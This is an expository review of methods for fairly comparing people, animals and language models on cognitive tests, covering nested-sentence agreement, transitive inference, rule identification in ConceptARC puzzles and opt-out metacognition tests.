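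*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* uses three or five objects, which the model adds or removes one at a time. The model has to name the blickets and say whether one is enough or all are needed. With five objects, it has 75 steps. There are only 32 combinations, and a model that changed objects in the right order could try them all in 31 steps, though the researchers describe 75 as too few to do this. The limit therefore leaves plenty of steps for a model that plans its tests well, but puts one that keeps clearing the machine and starting again at a disadvantage.

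How the evidence arrives can change the result for people too. In earlier experiments, adults only watched someone else's tests and did poorly on rules that required two objects together. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults chose their own tests and did well, using a fairly small number of informative ones. The researchers conclude that the earlier failures came from how people received the evidence, not from a fixed limit. They also gave the same tasks to language models. Comparing people who watched with models that experimented, or the reverse, would have been unfair to the group that watched.

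Unlike Blaisdell's rats, which had only one lever to press, a model in these tests has to decide which action would be most informative. Since it can do so in text, it doesn't need to judge angles or distances, but the task no longer tests whether the model can recognise causes in a moving scene.

### Should every subject take the same test?

Changing a test to suit each subject makes scores harder to compare. The children in the arena used arrow keys, the programs from 2019 chose an action at every step, and the language models wrote scripts. If a child scores 61% and a model 20%, the difference could come from the different ways they controlled their actions.

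José Hernández-Orallo, who helped design the arena, had already proposed an answer with the computer scientist David Dowe. In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2013), they argue for universal tests, which give every subject the same task through an interface adapted to that subject. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking would have done badly on a conventional intelligence test because he could not speak or write quickly. Giving him more time and a different way to answer would not have made the questions easier. They say a fair interface neither adds nor hides information about the task.

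Even two interfaces that contain the same information may not be equally easy to use. People do much better on one of the researchers' own tests when it appears as a picture than when the same information appears as a string of characters. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo therefore propose trying many configurations and keeping the best score:

U(π, M, Θ) = max over θ in Θ of [ lim as τ → ∞ of Υ(π, M, θ, τ) ]

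Here π is the subject, M is the set of tasks and Θ is the set of configurations. One configuration, θ, might show each item for two seconds in high detail, and another for ten seconds in low detail. Υ is the subject's score after testing for a time τ. U is the highest score the subject would reach in any configuration, given unlimited testing in each. If a model eventually passed 20% of the arena's tasks by writing angles and 50% by choosing one step at a time, U would be 50%.

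This rule protects subjects from a badly chosen interface, but nobody can try every possible interface. The best score so far may therefore always be too low, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge. They also warn that a long search for the right interface may teach the subject the task, making the score too high. Researchers can avoid this with many artificial systems by resetting them between attempts.

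Even with resetting, luck can inflate scores. A subject that guesses and is right half the time has about a 7% chance of getting at least 9 out of 12. If a researcher tries 20 interfaces with 12 trials each, the chance that at least one produces such a score is 1 − 0.927²⁰, or about 78%. The formula avoids this by assuming unlimited testing, but real experiments are short. A researcher can correct for luck by choosing the interface on one set of trials and then scoring the subject on new ones.

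Sharing a task also does not guarantee that a test measures the right thing. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe an early trial in which people and a simple learning program did the same exercises through different interfaces. The people did not clearly outperform the program, and the researchers concluded that the exercises did not measure intelligence properly. In 2003 Dowe and a colleague had written a small program that did fairly well on many ordinary IQ tests, though nobody would have called it intelligent.

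The alternative is to adapt the task as well as the interface to the subject. Animal researchers often have to do this, because no interface would make the jays' food-storing task suitable for cuttlefish. A new interface may also change a task that looks the same, as when pulling a string became reversing against a block in the arena. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo themselves accept that measuring the same ability in different people sometimes requires different tests.

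Universal tests are better when every subject can be given the same task, as with the blicket machine. Matched tests are better when a single task would leave some subjects unable to show the ability at all. But raw scores from matched tests should not be used to rank subjects, because results such as a cuttlefish's eight correct choices out of ten and a jay's first search in a tray have no common scale.

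Researchers can still change only one thing about a test and compare how each subject's performance changes. In the arena, they could put a ball in plain view on some trials and hide it behind a wall on others, keeping the route and the controls the same. If a language model reached the visible ball but not the hidden one, its trouble with angles could not explain the difference. Children could take the same two tests with arrow keys, and researchers could compare how much each group's performance drops when the ball is hidden. This works only if the subject usually reaches the visible ball, because one that nearly always fails can hardly do worse.

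## Nested sentences: how unequal test conditions reversed a comparison of people and language models

Comparing subjects by changing one thing at a time works only if researchers notice what else differs between them. In a dispute about grammar, researchers at first overlooked a difference in the instructions.

The dispute concerns centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the outer clause is "the keys are red", and the inner one specifies which keys. A reader has to match "man" with "holds" while keeping the plural "keys" in mind for "are". The nearest noun doesn't determine the form of the verb, so "holds" stays singular even if "cabinet" becomes "cabinets".

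A writer can add another level, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat." On the standard account, English grammar allows any number of levels, but most people get lost by the second. Linguists usually explain this by saying that people know the grammar but run out of memory. These sentences were therefore a textbook example of competence without performance long before anyone tested language models on them.

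### The first comparison

Yair Lakretz and several colleagues tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The students saw 180 correct sentences, 180 with a verb in the wrong number, and 180 fillers. They made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one but stayed above chance on both. A recurrent network, an older type of language model, fell below chance on the inner verb.

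Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) then tested transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*. They gave four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 the beginning of a sentence and checked whether each model gave a higher probability to the correct verb, such as "holds", or to the incorrect "hold". A model choosing at random would be right half the time.

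When the inner clause was short, as in "The keys that the man holds", the models almost always preferred the correct inner verb. But when three more words put a singular noun between two plural ones, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets", all four models preferred the wrong inner verb more than half the time. They still did better than chance on the outer verb. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers share the older networks' weakness in processing nested structure.

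### What the people had been told

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, points out that the students had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received none. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (2023), a later experiment, shows how much help such participants can get. Its instructions included sample sentences and a warning that some might be "a bit weird". People then did five practice trials, and after every answer a cross on the screen turned green or red.

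The researcher Andrew Lampinen gave language models something similar. He put two or eight example sentences in the prompts for two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the settings a network adjusts in training). Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, notes that two examples gave the models less information than the instructions gave the students.

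| Subjects | Help before the test | Result on nested sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Italian-speaking students | Instructions, examples and feedback | Above chance, with most errors on the inner verb |
| GPT-2, four sizes | None | Below chance on the inner verb in one condition |
| Chinchilla, 7 billion parameters | Two examples | At least as good as people, and better on the more complex sentences |
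| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | Two examples | Better than people on almost all structures |
| Both Chinchilla models | Eight examples | Significantly better than with two |

Chinchilla is a newer and larger model than GPT-2, so the examples may not fully explain its better performance. Size alone probably doesn't explain it either, because GPT-3, which is larger than either version of Chinchilla, also did no better than chance on the difficult condition. The improvement from two examples to eight is clearer evidence that the examples helped, since the models were the same both times.

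Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that, even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met a difficult structure. Averaging over the whole session had hidden this, as it did with the crows that learned while dropping stones. The original comparison was therefore between people who had practised the task and models that had not.

### Newer models and hurried readers

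The claim that language models do worse than people on these sentences is now out of date. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (Hardt, 2025) found that GPT-4 was highly accurate even with three or four levels of embedding, whereas people have great difficulty with more than one. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence. On sentences with two levels of embedding, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 answered 98% of questions correctly, compared with 32.3% for people.

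This time the conditions favoured the models. The people saw each word for 0.4 seconds and could not look back. They then had five seconds to answer, and late answers counted as wrong. Each person did two practice items and a single test sentence. The models had the whole sentence available while they answered. Concluding from the 32.3% that people lack the grammar of nested clauses would repeat the original mistake, this time about people instead of models.

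In the same study, GPT-5 was weaker on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. For example, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" does not mean that the man hunted the deer. With its reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5 answered 47% of questions about these sentences correctly, compared with 26% for people. With the effort set to high, it answered about 89% correctly. Its score on nested sentences was 98% at both settings.

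### Firestone's argument for fair comparisons

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone argued that researchers too often take a machine's strange errors as proof that it works differently from a person. Psychologists who study infants are more careful. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so poor control of their hands could explain the dropped toys.

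Firestone uses experiments on image recognition to illustrate three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. One is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes to a picture that people cannot see may mislead a network, so one team put a model of the human retina in front of its networks. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the team had to change the picture so much that people who glimpsed it often saw a dog too.

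Researchers can also test people under a machine's limitation. Some networks confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance.

Sometimes each subject needs different material. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but they suddenly fail if the patch is slightly smaller. Networks' performance seemed to decline gradually, but the researchers had chosen the patches to suit people. When another team chose patches to suit the networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

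Lampinen applied the same reasoning by giving the model examples as a counterpart to the students' instructions. Letting people reread the sentence and take their time could make the 2025 comparison fairer.

Firestone argues that fair tests can also confirm a difference between people and machines. This is his reply to the objection that any failure by a machine could now be blamed on the test, as Macphail's argument allowed for animals. In one study, nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned other relations, such as whether one shape was inside another. On one same-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone could find no limitation on input, answers or materials that would explain this. The networks might still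 have shown the ability on another test, but their failure was much stronger evidence that they lacked it than GPT-2's failure had been in its case.

### Two biases and an inflated standard

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the nested sentences to illustrate a bias they call auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model's failure on a test always shows that it lacks the capacity in question. The model may instead have failed because of an auxiliary demand or because it did too little computation before answering. GPT-5's improvement on garden-path sentences illustrates the second cause.

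The wording of a question can create an auxiliary demand. Researchers can ask a model which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often produces better results, because the model does not have to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

Critics object that nobody can measure such probabilities in people, and that people judge whether a sentence is grammatical without comparing it to another. Millière replies that a consistent preference between two nearly identical sentences still shows sensitivity to the feature that differs. This is a good reply if the aim is to find out what the model has learned, but it's less convincing as a defence of ranking the model against people who did a different task.

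GPT-2 failed even on the probability measure, so trouble with answering questions cannot explain its errors. They may instead arise because a model trained to predict text estimates what people are likely to write, including their mistakes. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) gives the example "The keys to the cabinet is on the table", which is ungrammatical but likely. A few carefully written examples may make the correct verb more probable by indicating what kind of text comes next.

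Millière and Rathkopf call the other bias mechanistic chauvinism. Someone with this bias accepts that a model performs as well as people do, but treats any important difference in method as proof that the model lacks the real capacity. Current models may handle nested sentences well partly because they can consult every earlier word, while people rely on a limited memory. This difference in method is no reason to dismiss the models' success.

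In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for combining a human-centred definition of a capacity with an exaggerated view of how well humans perform. It can lead researchers to overlook the help people get. In some comparisons, for example, children sat on a familiar adult's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers from behind Plexiglas.

It can also distort how researchers count experience. Critics complain that networks need far more examples than people do. But human vision takes in about 10 to 12 images a second, so a baby's ten minutes with a new toy, which common sense might count as one example, provides 6,000 to 7,200 views. Buckner adds that the brain may replay them during sleep, and puts the fair total in the tens of thousands.

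Buckner leaves language out of this analysis, though he says the same biases affect it. The comparison on nested sentences fits his description well. GPT-2 failed to meet a standard set by people who had instructions, practice and feedback, but people without much practice failed to meet it too.

### Addition and tokens

The trouble tokens caused with large sums is a simpler example of an auxiliary demand. Suppose a model receives digits in groups of three, counted from the left. It gets 1234 as "123" and "4", but 567 as a single token. To add the numbers, it has to work out that the 4 lines up with the 7 at the end of "567". If the groups are counted from the right, 1234 becomes "1" and "234". The model can then add 234 and 567 to get 801 and put the 1 in front, giving 1801.

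A model might also add correctly without carrying digits from column to column the way children learn to. Millière and Rathkopf argue that this should not count against the model if its method is general. They contrast such a method with a lookup table, a stored list of sums and answers. A table covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 would need a million entries. It would get a perfect score on a test with those numbers but fail on 1,000 + 1.

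No actual system can add numbers of unlimited length, and people make mistakes in long sums too. A better sign of a general method is that the subject improves when given more time or somewhere to write. A person who fails at a long sum in their head may succeed on paper because they already know what to do, whereas more paper would not help a lookup table.

A network can also fail on new problems even though it has learned a general method for solving them. Researchers trained small networks on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks first memorised answers and then developed a general method, but for a while the memorised answers interfered with it on new problems. Millière and Rathkopf therefore want researchers to examine a network's internal workings as well as its answers.

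### When help becomes teaching

The most serious objection to Lampinen's test is that the examples might have taught Chinchilla the ability the researchers wanted to measure, in which case its success would not show that it had the ability beforehand. Two examples seem too few to teach agreement across nested clauses, but the model might have learned a shortcut from them. If the inner verb were singular in both examples, a model could copy the singular and succeed in the condition that GPT-2 failed.

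Success on sentences that differ from the examples is better evidence. Amouyal and colleagues gave their models examples of how to answer questions but deliberately left out all the structures they were testing, so the 98% scores cannot come from copying a nested sentence in the prompt. Researchers could also give the same examples to a network known to lack the grammar. If it passed, the examples would be supplying grammar that the test is meant to measure.

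Chinchilla may have improved between two examples and eight because the extra examples made the task clearer, or because they taught it the grammar. The same question applies to people. If eight examples taught Chinchilla the grammar, feedback over a long experiment could have taught the students how to handle these sentences too.

Researchers also can't always tell which demands are auxiliary. Millière and Rathkopf say that an auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. Asking for an explicit grammar judgement meets both conditions. The shuffled-alphabet puzzles are harder to classify. Taylor Webb and colleagues argued that these puzzles require models to count positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool, and that failure is therefore weak evidence about their ability to reason by analogy. But keeping track of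 positions could be part of applying the rule to a new alphabet. Researchers can reasonably treat it as auxiliary or as part of the capacity, as long as they make the same choice when testing people.

### Grammar or plausibility

A model could also answer questions about nested sentences by guessing what usually happens. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", it needs little grammar to work out who chased whom. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, compared such sentences with implausible ones that had the same structure, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." The sentences had up to six levels of embedding.

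At the first level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered nearly all the easiest questions correctly, whether or not the sentence was plausible. At the sixth level, it got 81% right for plausible sentences but only 43% for implausible ones, so it was evidently relying on plausibility when the structure became too complex. With its reasoning mode on, the scores rose to 95% and 92%, almost closing the gap. In Gemini and DeepSeek models, however, reasoning helped more with the plausible sentences.

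This is good evidence that some of the models' success came from a shortcut, but it does not show that they had no grammar. Claude did well on implausible sentences when the nesting was shallow. In an earlier experiment that Millière describes, researchers replaced the main words of sentences with random ones. Recurrent networks still chose the right verb almost as often, and transformers outperformed them. It is less clear whether people rely on plausibility in the same way, because Madhusudan and colleagues tested only 24 people, and each human score came from three people answering six questions.

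The internal workings of a network can show that a limit is real. Lakretz and colleagues had found that recurrent networks use only a few units to carry a noun's number across a long gap. This suggested that the networks could keep track of one such noun but not two at once, as nested sentences require, and further simulations confirmed it. Lakretz and colleagues had no such explanation for GPT-2, whose workings were poorly understood.

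Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a sensible place to start looking, but that a model need not match every feature of them. They are replying to those who would still insist on human cognition as the only standard, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learn from human text. Experiments should decide whether a model has a capacity, and a definition that requires a human mechanism would settle the question in advance. Buckner similarly warns against critics who keep redefining "real" learning, and discusses one definition under which children do not really learn to walk or talk.

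*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* raises a different objection, that current language models offer no good explanation of why people find each extra level of embedding harder. The distinction between grammar and memory does explain this. The objection is a reason not to treat a language model as a theory of how people process sentences, but not a reason to deny that the model can process them. A language model that handled four levels as easily as one would be better at the task than people are, and therefore a poor model of a human reader.

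## Transitive inference: checking how a language model reaches the right answer

A model that correctly answers a question about nested clauses may have followed the grammar or guessed what was plausible. A similar problem arises with transitive inference, which means working out how two things are related from their relations to other things. For example, if Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Carl, Ana must be older than Carl. Psychologists long regarded this as a mark of logical thought, but pigeons and rats can pass tests of it. Researchers have therefore spent decades looking for methods to tell reasoning from simpler ways of reaching the same answer, and some now apply them to language models.

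### The five-item task

Experimenters can't tell a pigeon that A ranks above B, so they give it food for choosing A. The usual task has five pictures, A to E. During training, the animal sees only the neighbouring pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E, and gets food for choosing the earlier picture in each. The experimenter then offers it a choice between B and D, which it has never seen together.

An animal can get any pair that includes A or E right by remembering that A always brought food and E never did. B and D are harder because each brought food when paired with one neighbour but not with the other. In a list of five, B–D is the only new pair without an end item, so the test needs at least five items.

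*Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) reports that squirrel monkeys, the first animals to take this test, did about as well as four-year-old children. Researchers have since found some form of transitive inference in at least 20 species.

### How rewards alone could put the items in order

An animal might choose B over D only because B has brought food at a higher rate. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* describes how this could happen. A always brings food, so the animal soon stops choosing B when A is there. Suppose it wrongly chooses B twice in the A–B trials and D six times in the C–D trials, and gets food from each 14 times. B has then brought food in 14 of 16 choices (88%) and D in 14 of 20 (70%).

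Reward values could also order the items if B and D had identical records. According to value transfer theory, some of an item's value leaks to the item beside it. As an illustration, suppose each item gains a fifth of the value of the better item in its pair:

value = own rate of reward + 0.2 × value of the item ranked just above

If A's own rate is 1, E's is 0 and the others' are 0.5, then A is worth 1, B 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.70, C 0.64, D about 0.63 and E about 0.13. These values are in the right order, even though the animal has learned only how good each picture is.

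Olga Lazareva and Edward Wasserman tested such explanations by giving pigeons hundreds of extra D–E trials. If these trials raised D's own rate of reward to 0.8 in the calculation above, D would be worth 0.93 and the pigeons should prefer it to B, but they still preferred B. In computer simulations of several associative models, the same extra training reduced performance to chance or produced a bias towards D.

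Jensen and colleagues adapted this control for three monkeys and 33 students, using seven items and starting with a block of F–G trials. When F first appeared with a new picture, the monkeys chose it less than half the time and the students about 80% of the time. This doesn't show that the monkeys reason better, because they had done between 20 and 76 sessions, each with new pictures, and could have learned that the item rewarded at the start ranks low. The students did one session and quickly corrected their mistake.

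The simpler explanation seems to be enough for honeybees. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) held bees in small tubes and controlled every reward so that odours B and D had equally good records. The bees responded equally to both. But they smelled only one odour at a time, with minutes between trials, so they may have had little reason to treat the odours as an ordered list. In an earlier study, wasps that could move freely preferred B.

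Even members of one species may solve the task differently. Drake University's *relational learning* reports that damage to the hippocampus impaired only pigeons that were not relying on reward values. Allen (2006) notes that associative explanations were refined on the five-item task, and that it is unclear how well they extend to a troop of monkeys with scores of ranked members.

### What the errors can reveal

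Animals and people usually do better when two items are further apart in the order, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect. This could happen because the subject arranges the items along a mental line, where neighbours are easy to confuse, but reward values can also produce it. In the calculation above, the values of B and C differ by 0.06, and those of B and D differ by 0.07.

Reasoning through the pairs one at a time should have the opposite effect, because every step takes time and may go wrong. If each step is right 95% of the time, a conclusion that needs four steps will be right only about 81% of the time.

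*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns in the same 40 people. The participants learned the order of seven pictures from feedback on neighbouring pairs. When asked about those pictures from memory, they were more accurate on distant pairs. When asked about new pictures, with the neighbouring pairs on the screen, they were slower and less accurate on distant pairs.

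A subject might also just look up the answer. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to answer questions about neighbouring pairs that appeared in their context. The networks learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. They beat chance on new pairs that included an end item but failed on the other new pairs.

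| How the subject answers | New pairs without an end item | Extra D–E training |
|---|---|---|
| Compares reward values | Easier when further apart | Should shift choices from B to D |
| Compares places on a mental line | Easier when further apart | Should matter little |
| Reasons step by step | Harder and slower when further apart | Should matter little |
| Looks up a matching pair | Chance at every distance | Should matter little |

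### GPT-4o takes the test

In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with methods from animal research. In their first experiment, they gave the model a prompt listing the six neighbouring pairs from a seven-item order and asked it about every possible pair. The items were animal names ordered from largest to smallest, animal names in the reverse order, or random eight-character strings. The relation was written as either "bigger" or ">".

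The second experiment was closer to the animal task. In each trial, the researchers showed GPT-4o two unrelated words, asked it to choose one, and told it whether its choice was correct. Training took 60 trials, ten for each neighbouring pair, and GPT-4o learned each pair within three to five trials. The researchers then asked it to choose between words they had never shown it together. They repeated this ten times with the words in different orders.

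| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Simple question about A and C | 100% |
| Simple question about B and D | 100% |
| Animals in true order of size | 97% |
| Random strings | 92% |
| Animals in reverse order of size | 78% |
| Words learned by trial and error | 40%, roughly chance |

Rane and colleagues based the design on five principles, one of which is to create controls as an opponent would, by looking for other ways the subject could succeed. They cite chimpanzees that matched pictures with over 90% accuracy but had learned 17 separate rules instead of the general idea of matching. The switch between "bigger" and ">" was a control of this kind, since the wording should not affect someone who understands the order.

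Another principle is to vary the materials, so the test used three kinds of item. In one experiment, pigeons memorised individual answers when there were 24 pictures but used a general rule when there were up to 768. If the test had used only one set of animal names, GPT-4o could have answered from what it had learned about animals in training instead of from the prompt.

Rane and colleagues also recommend studying types of failure, so they broke the scores down by distance and position. GPT-4o made few errors on the pairs listed in the prompt, and most of those errors were on pairs near the middle of the list. On all six combinations of items and wording, it did better on pairs that were farther apart in the list, as animals do. But in a seven-item list, every pair five or six places apart includes an end item, so some of this advantage may not be due to distance.

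The trial-and-error task applied the researchers' principle of keeping behaviour separate from mechanism. If one general ability had produced all the earlier successes, GPT-4o should have done about as well without any word for the relation. When the mechanism is unknown, the researchers suggest adding the word "functional", as biologists do when they say meerkats "functionally" teach their pups to handle prey.

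The remaining principle is to suit the test to how the subject works. GPT-4o worked with words and received instructions that no animal would get. But the trial-and-error task removed the words describing the relation, which may have made the test less suitable for a language model.

Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. Their results show that its success depended heavily on the materials, but the two lowest scores are weaker evidence of a missing ability than they seem. The reversed animals contradicted what the model had learned about real animals, and this kind of conflict affects people too. When Russin and colleagues gave people statements about the weights of nine animals, those given statements based on a shuffled order of weights did worse than those given true statements.

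The trial-and-error task has a more basic problem. A subject that learns that A beats B and B beats C can't deduce that A beats C unless it also knows that the items form an order. Rock beats scissors and scissors beat paper, for example, but paper beats rock. Geerts and colleagues make this point about their own networks, and say that success on such a test shows a learner's bias towards finding an order more than its ability to reason. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had not realised what the task required were also at chance on the critical pairs.

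Rane and colleagues also do not make clear which pairs they used in this test. They say they left out words near the ends of the list, but they report distances of up to six, and only A and G are six places apart. If they included that pair, chance performance would be surprising, because A had always been correct and G always wrong. It would suggest trouble with the task in general, not just with inferring the order.

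GPT-4o is also an old model by now. Russin and colleagues tested newer and older models with downloadable weights, and left out the end items. The models usually did better on items further apart when the facts were familiar, such as which country has more people, and worse when the facts were made up, about people's heights. Of 18 models, 15 showed both patterns, as the human participants had. When the models could write out their reasoning, they did better on the made-up facts, and nearly all needed more text for distant pairs.

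### Right answers from the wrong rule

Asking for the rule behind a correct answer is a more direct check. Mitchell's group did this with the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, which come from ConceptARC, a set covering 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Models gave the intended rule for about 70% of their correct grids, and people for about 90% of theirs.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the full study, gives examples of the other rules. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid for the test. On other puzzles, similar rules happened to give the right grid.

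With text versions of the puzzles, o3 produced 76% of the grids correctly, slightly more than people's 73%. Among correct answers, o3 and Gemini gave the intended rule about 72% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 80%. The human figure of 90% is less certain because it leaves out the 19% of people's rules that Beger and colleagues could not classify. If all of those rules had missed the intended idea, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's.

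People also saw colours, while the models received numbers. Nobody has tested whether people given numbers would use similar shortcuts. Given images instead, o3 got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. Accuracy therefore overstated how well o3 identified the intended rules on text and understated it on images.

The models' rules matched their grids in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, though a model could also get a match by producing the grid first and then describing it. When each model tried 48 of the puzzles three times, its three rules fell into the same category for only slightly more than half of the puzzles.

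### When the training text describes the test

Unlike pigeons, language models have probably been trained on descriptions of the five-item task, definitions of transitive inference and many worked examples. Rane and colleagues note that models generally define or demonstrate transitive inference persuasively when asked.

Even if a model's training text doesn't contain the answer to a particular question, it may describe the behaviour that people take as evidence of a capacity, and the model can reproduce that behaviour without having the capacity. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this gaming. It matters most for things like pain, since a system could learn to describe pain without feeling any. But a model that learned the rule of transitive inference from text and can apply it to new cases has the ability, just as a student who learned it from a teacher does. It is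 hard to show that the model applies the rule and doesn't just imitate familiar examples.

The most common remedy is to use new materials. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles about the same 16 ideas, and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Each puzzle has ten test grids, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that works only once. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right on average, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

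That score is low, but it is not a sign of guesswork. A model with an independent 63% chance on every grid would get all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The model's successes must be concentrated on certain puzzles, as they would be if it had found the rule for only some of them.

New materials can't remove a model's knowledge of how such problems usually work, but researchers can also make the responses arbitrary, as Rane and colleagues did with their unrelated words. The training text may describe the five-item task, but a model can't learn from it which of two randomly ordered words is correct. However, arbitrary responses may make the task harder in another way. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell describes research in which GPT-4 made more errors on otherwise equivalent tasks when the right answer was an unlikely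 piece of text. A model may therefore fail with arbitrary responses because it tends to predict likely text.

### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look inside the network for evidence that does not depend on how persuasive its answers are. When Geerts and colleagues trained a network on one fixed order, it arranged pairs internally by how far apart their items were, and it could answer questions about new pairs. The networks that copied matching answers had no such arrangement. Both kinds had learned to answer correctly for neighbouring pairs, so a test with only those pairs would have missed the difference.

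Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found a distance effect in small networks that made almost no errors. The networks' confidence and the internal separation between two items both increased with the items' distance in the order. In a large language model, Singh found that sizes and digits lay along a line, while months formed a circle.

A pattern inside a network might still play no part in its answers. Russin and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-32B by erasing the part of its internal activity that tracked the ranking of US states by population. The model then did worse when comparing states from memory, but could still reason through comparisons given in the prompt. They also disabled 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier text. These were the heads that gave the most weight to the relevant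 comparisons while the model reasoned. This made its reasoning less accurate but had little effect on its memory for the states.

These results are much stronger evidence of two separate processes than the distance effects alone, because each intervention damaged one ability and largely spared the other. They also make gaming an unlikely explanation, since a model could imitate descriptions of transitive inference without this internal division. But such experiments require access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models.

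### Do animal methods suit language models?

Some researchers think that methods designed for animals without language are a poor way to study language models. These systems use enormous amounts of text and computing power, and depend so much on language that they may have too little in common with any animal. Rane and colleagues reply that comparative psychologists already study extremely varied kinds of intelligence and have found methods that work across them. They accept that the results for language models may be less interesting than they hope.

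Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) likewise argue in *Just aware enough* that evaluations of artificial systems should fit what each system does, just as tests of crows and octopuses have to allow for their different lives. The objection therefore has some force against particular tests, since a trial-and-error task that suits a pigeon may tell us little about a model that could have been told the rule. It is much weaker against the use of controls and error patterns, which don't depend on the subject being an animal.

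The language-model research also suggests a new experiment for animals. Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that does worse on more distant pairs, as people do when they reason step by step. Most animal experiments train the pairs over many trials, which gives the animal time to build up values or a mental line. To look for reasoning, researchers could show a monkey several new pairs at once and test it immediately.

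## Uncertainty in animals: declining a question that is too hard

A pigeon in a transitive-inference test has to peck one of two pictures, even if it doesn't know which is right. In an opt-out test, the subject can also decline the question, usually for a smaller but certain reward. Researchers use these tests to study metacognition, which means monitoring one's own knowledge or decisions and using the result to guide behaviour, as a student does when skipping an exam question they expect to get wrong. Animals have taken opt-out tests since the 1990s, and language models have begun to take them.

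### When declining pays

Suppose a rat earns six food pellets for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns it 6p pellets on average, so it should decline when p is below one half. For example, it should answer when its chance is 90%, which earns 5.4 pellets on average, but decline when its chance is 40%, since answering would then earn only 2.4.

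Suppose a rat earns six pellets for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and three for declining. If there are only two possible answers, a blind guess earns three pellets on average, the same as declining. The rat then has no reason to decline unless it dislikes risk or does worse than chance. The blog post *Metacognition in the Rat* makes this criticism of a 2007 experiment with the same title, which used these payoffs. If a correct answer had earned five pellets, a rat should have declined whenever its chance of being right was below 60%. Adding possible answers also gives the rat a reason to decline. With four possible answers and the original payoffs, a blind guess earns 1.5 pellets on average, half as much as declining.

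### From dolphins to bees

In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues published one of the first of these tests, on a single bottlenose dolphin. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020) describes the procedure. The dolphin pressed one paddle if a tone was at 2,100 hertz and another if it was between 1,200 and 2,099 hertz. A third paddle replaced the question with an easy low tone, which the dolphin always got right. The dolphin was more likely to press this third paddle when the tone was close to 2,100 hertz. On such tones it also approached slowly, wavered between the paddles and swept its head from side to side.

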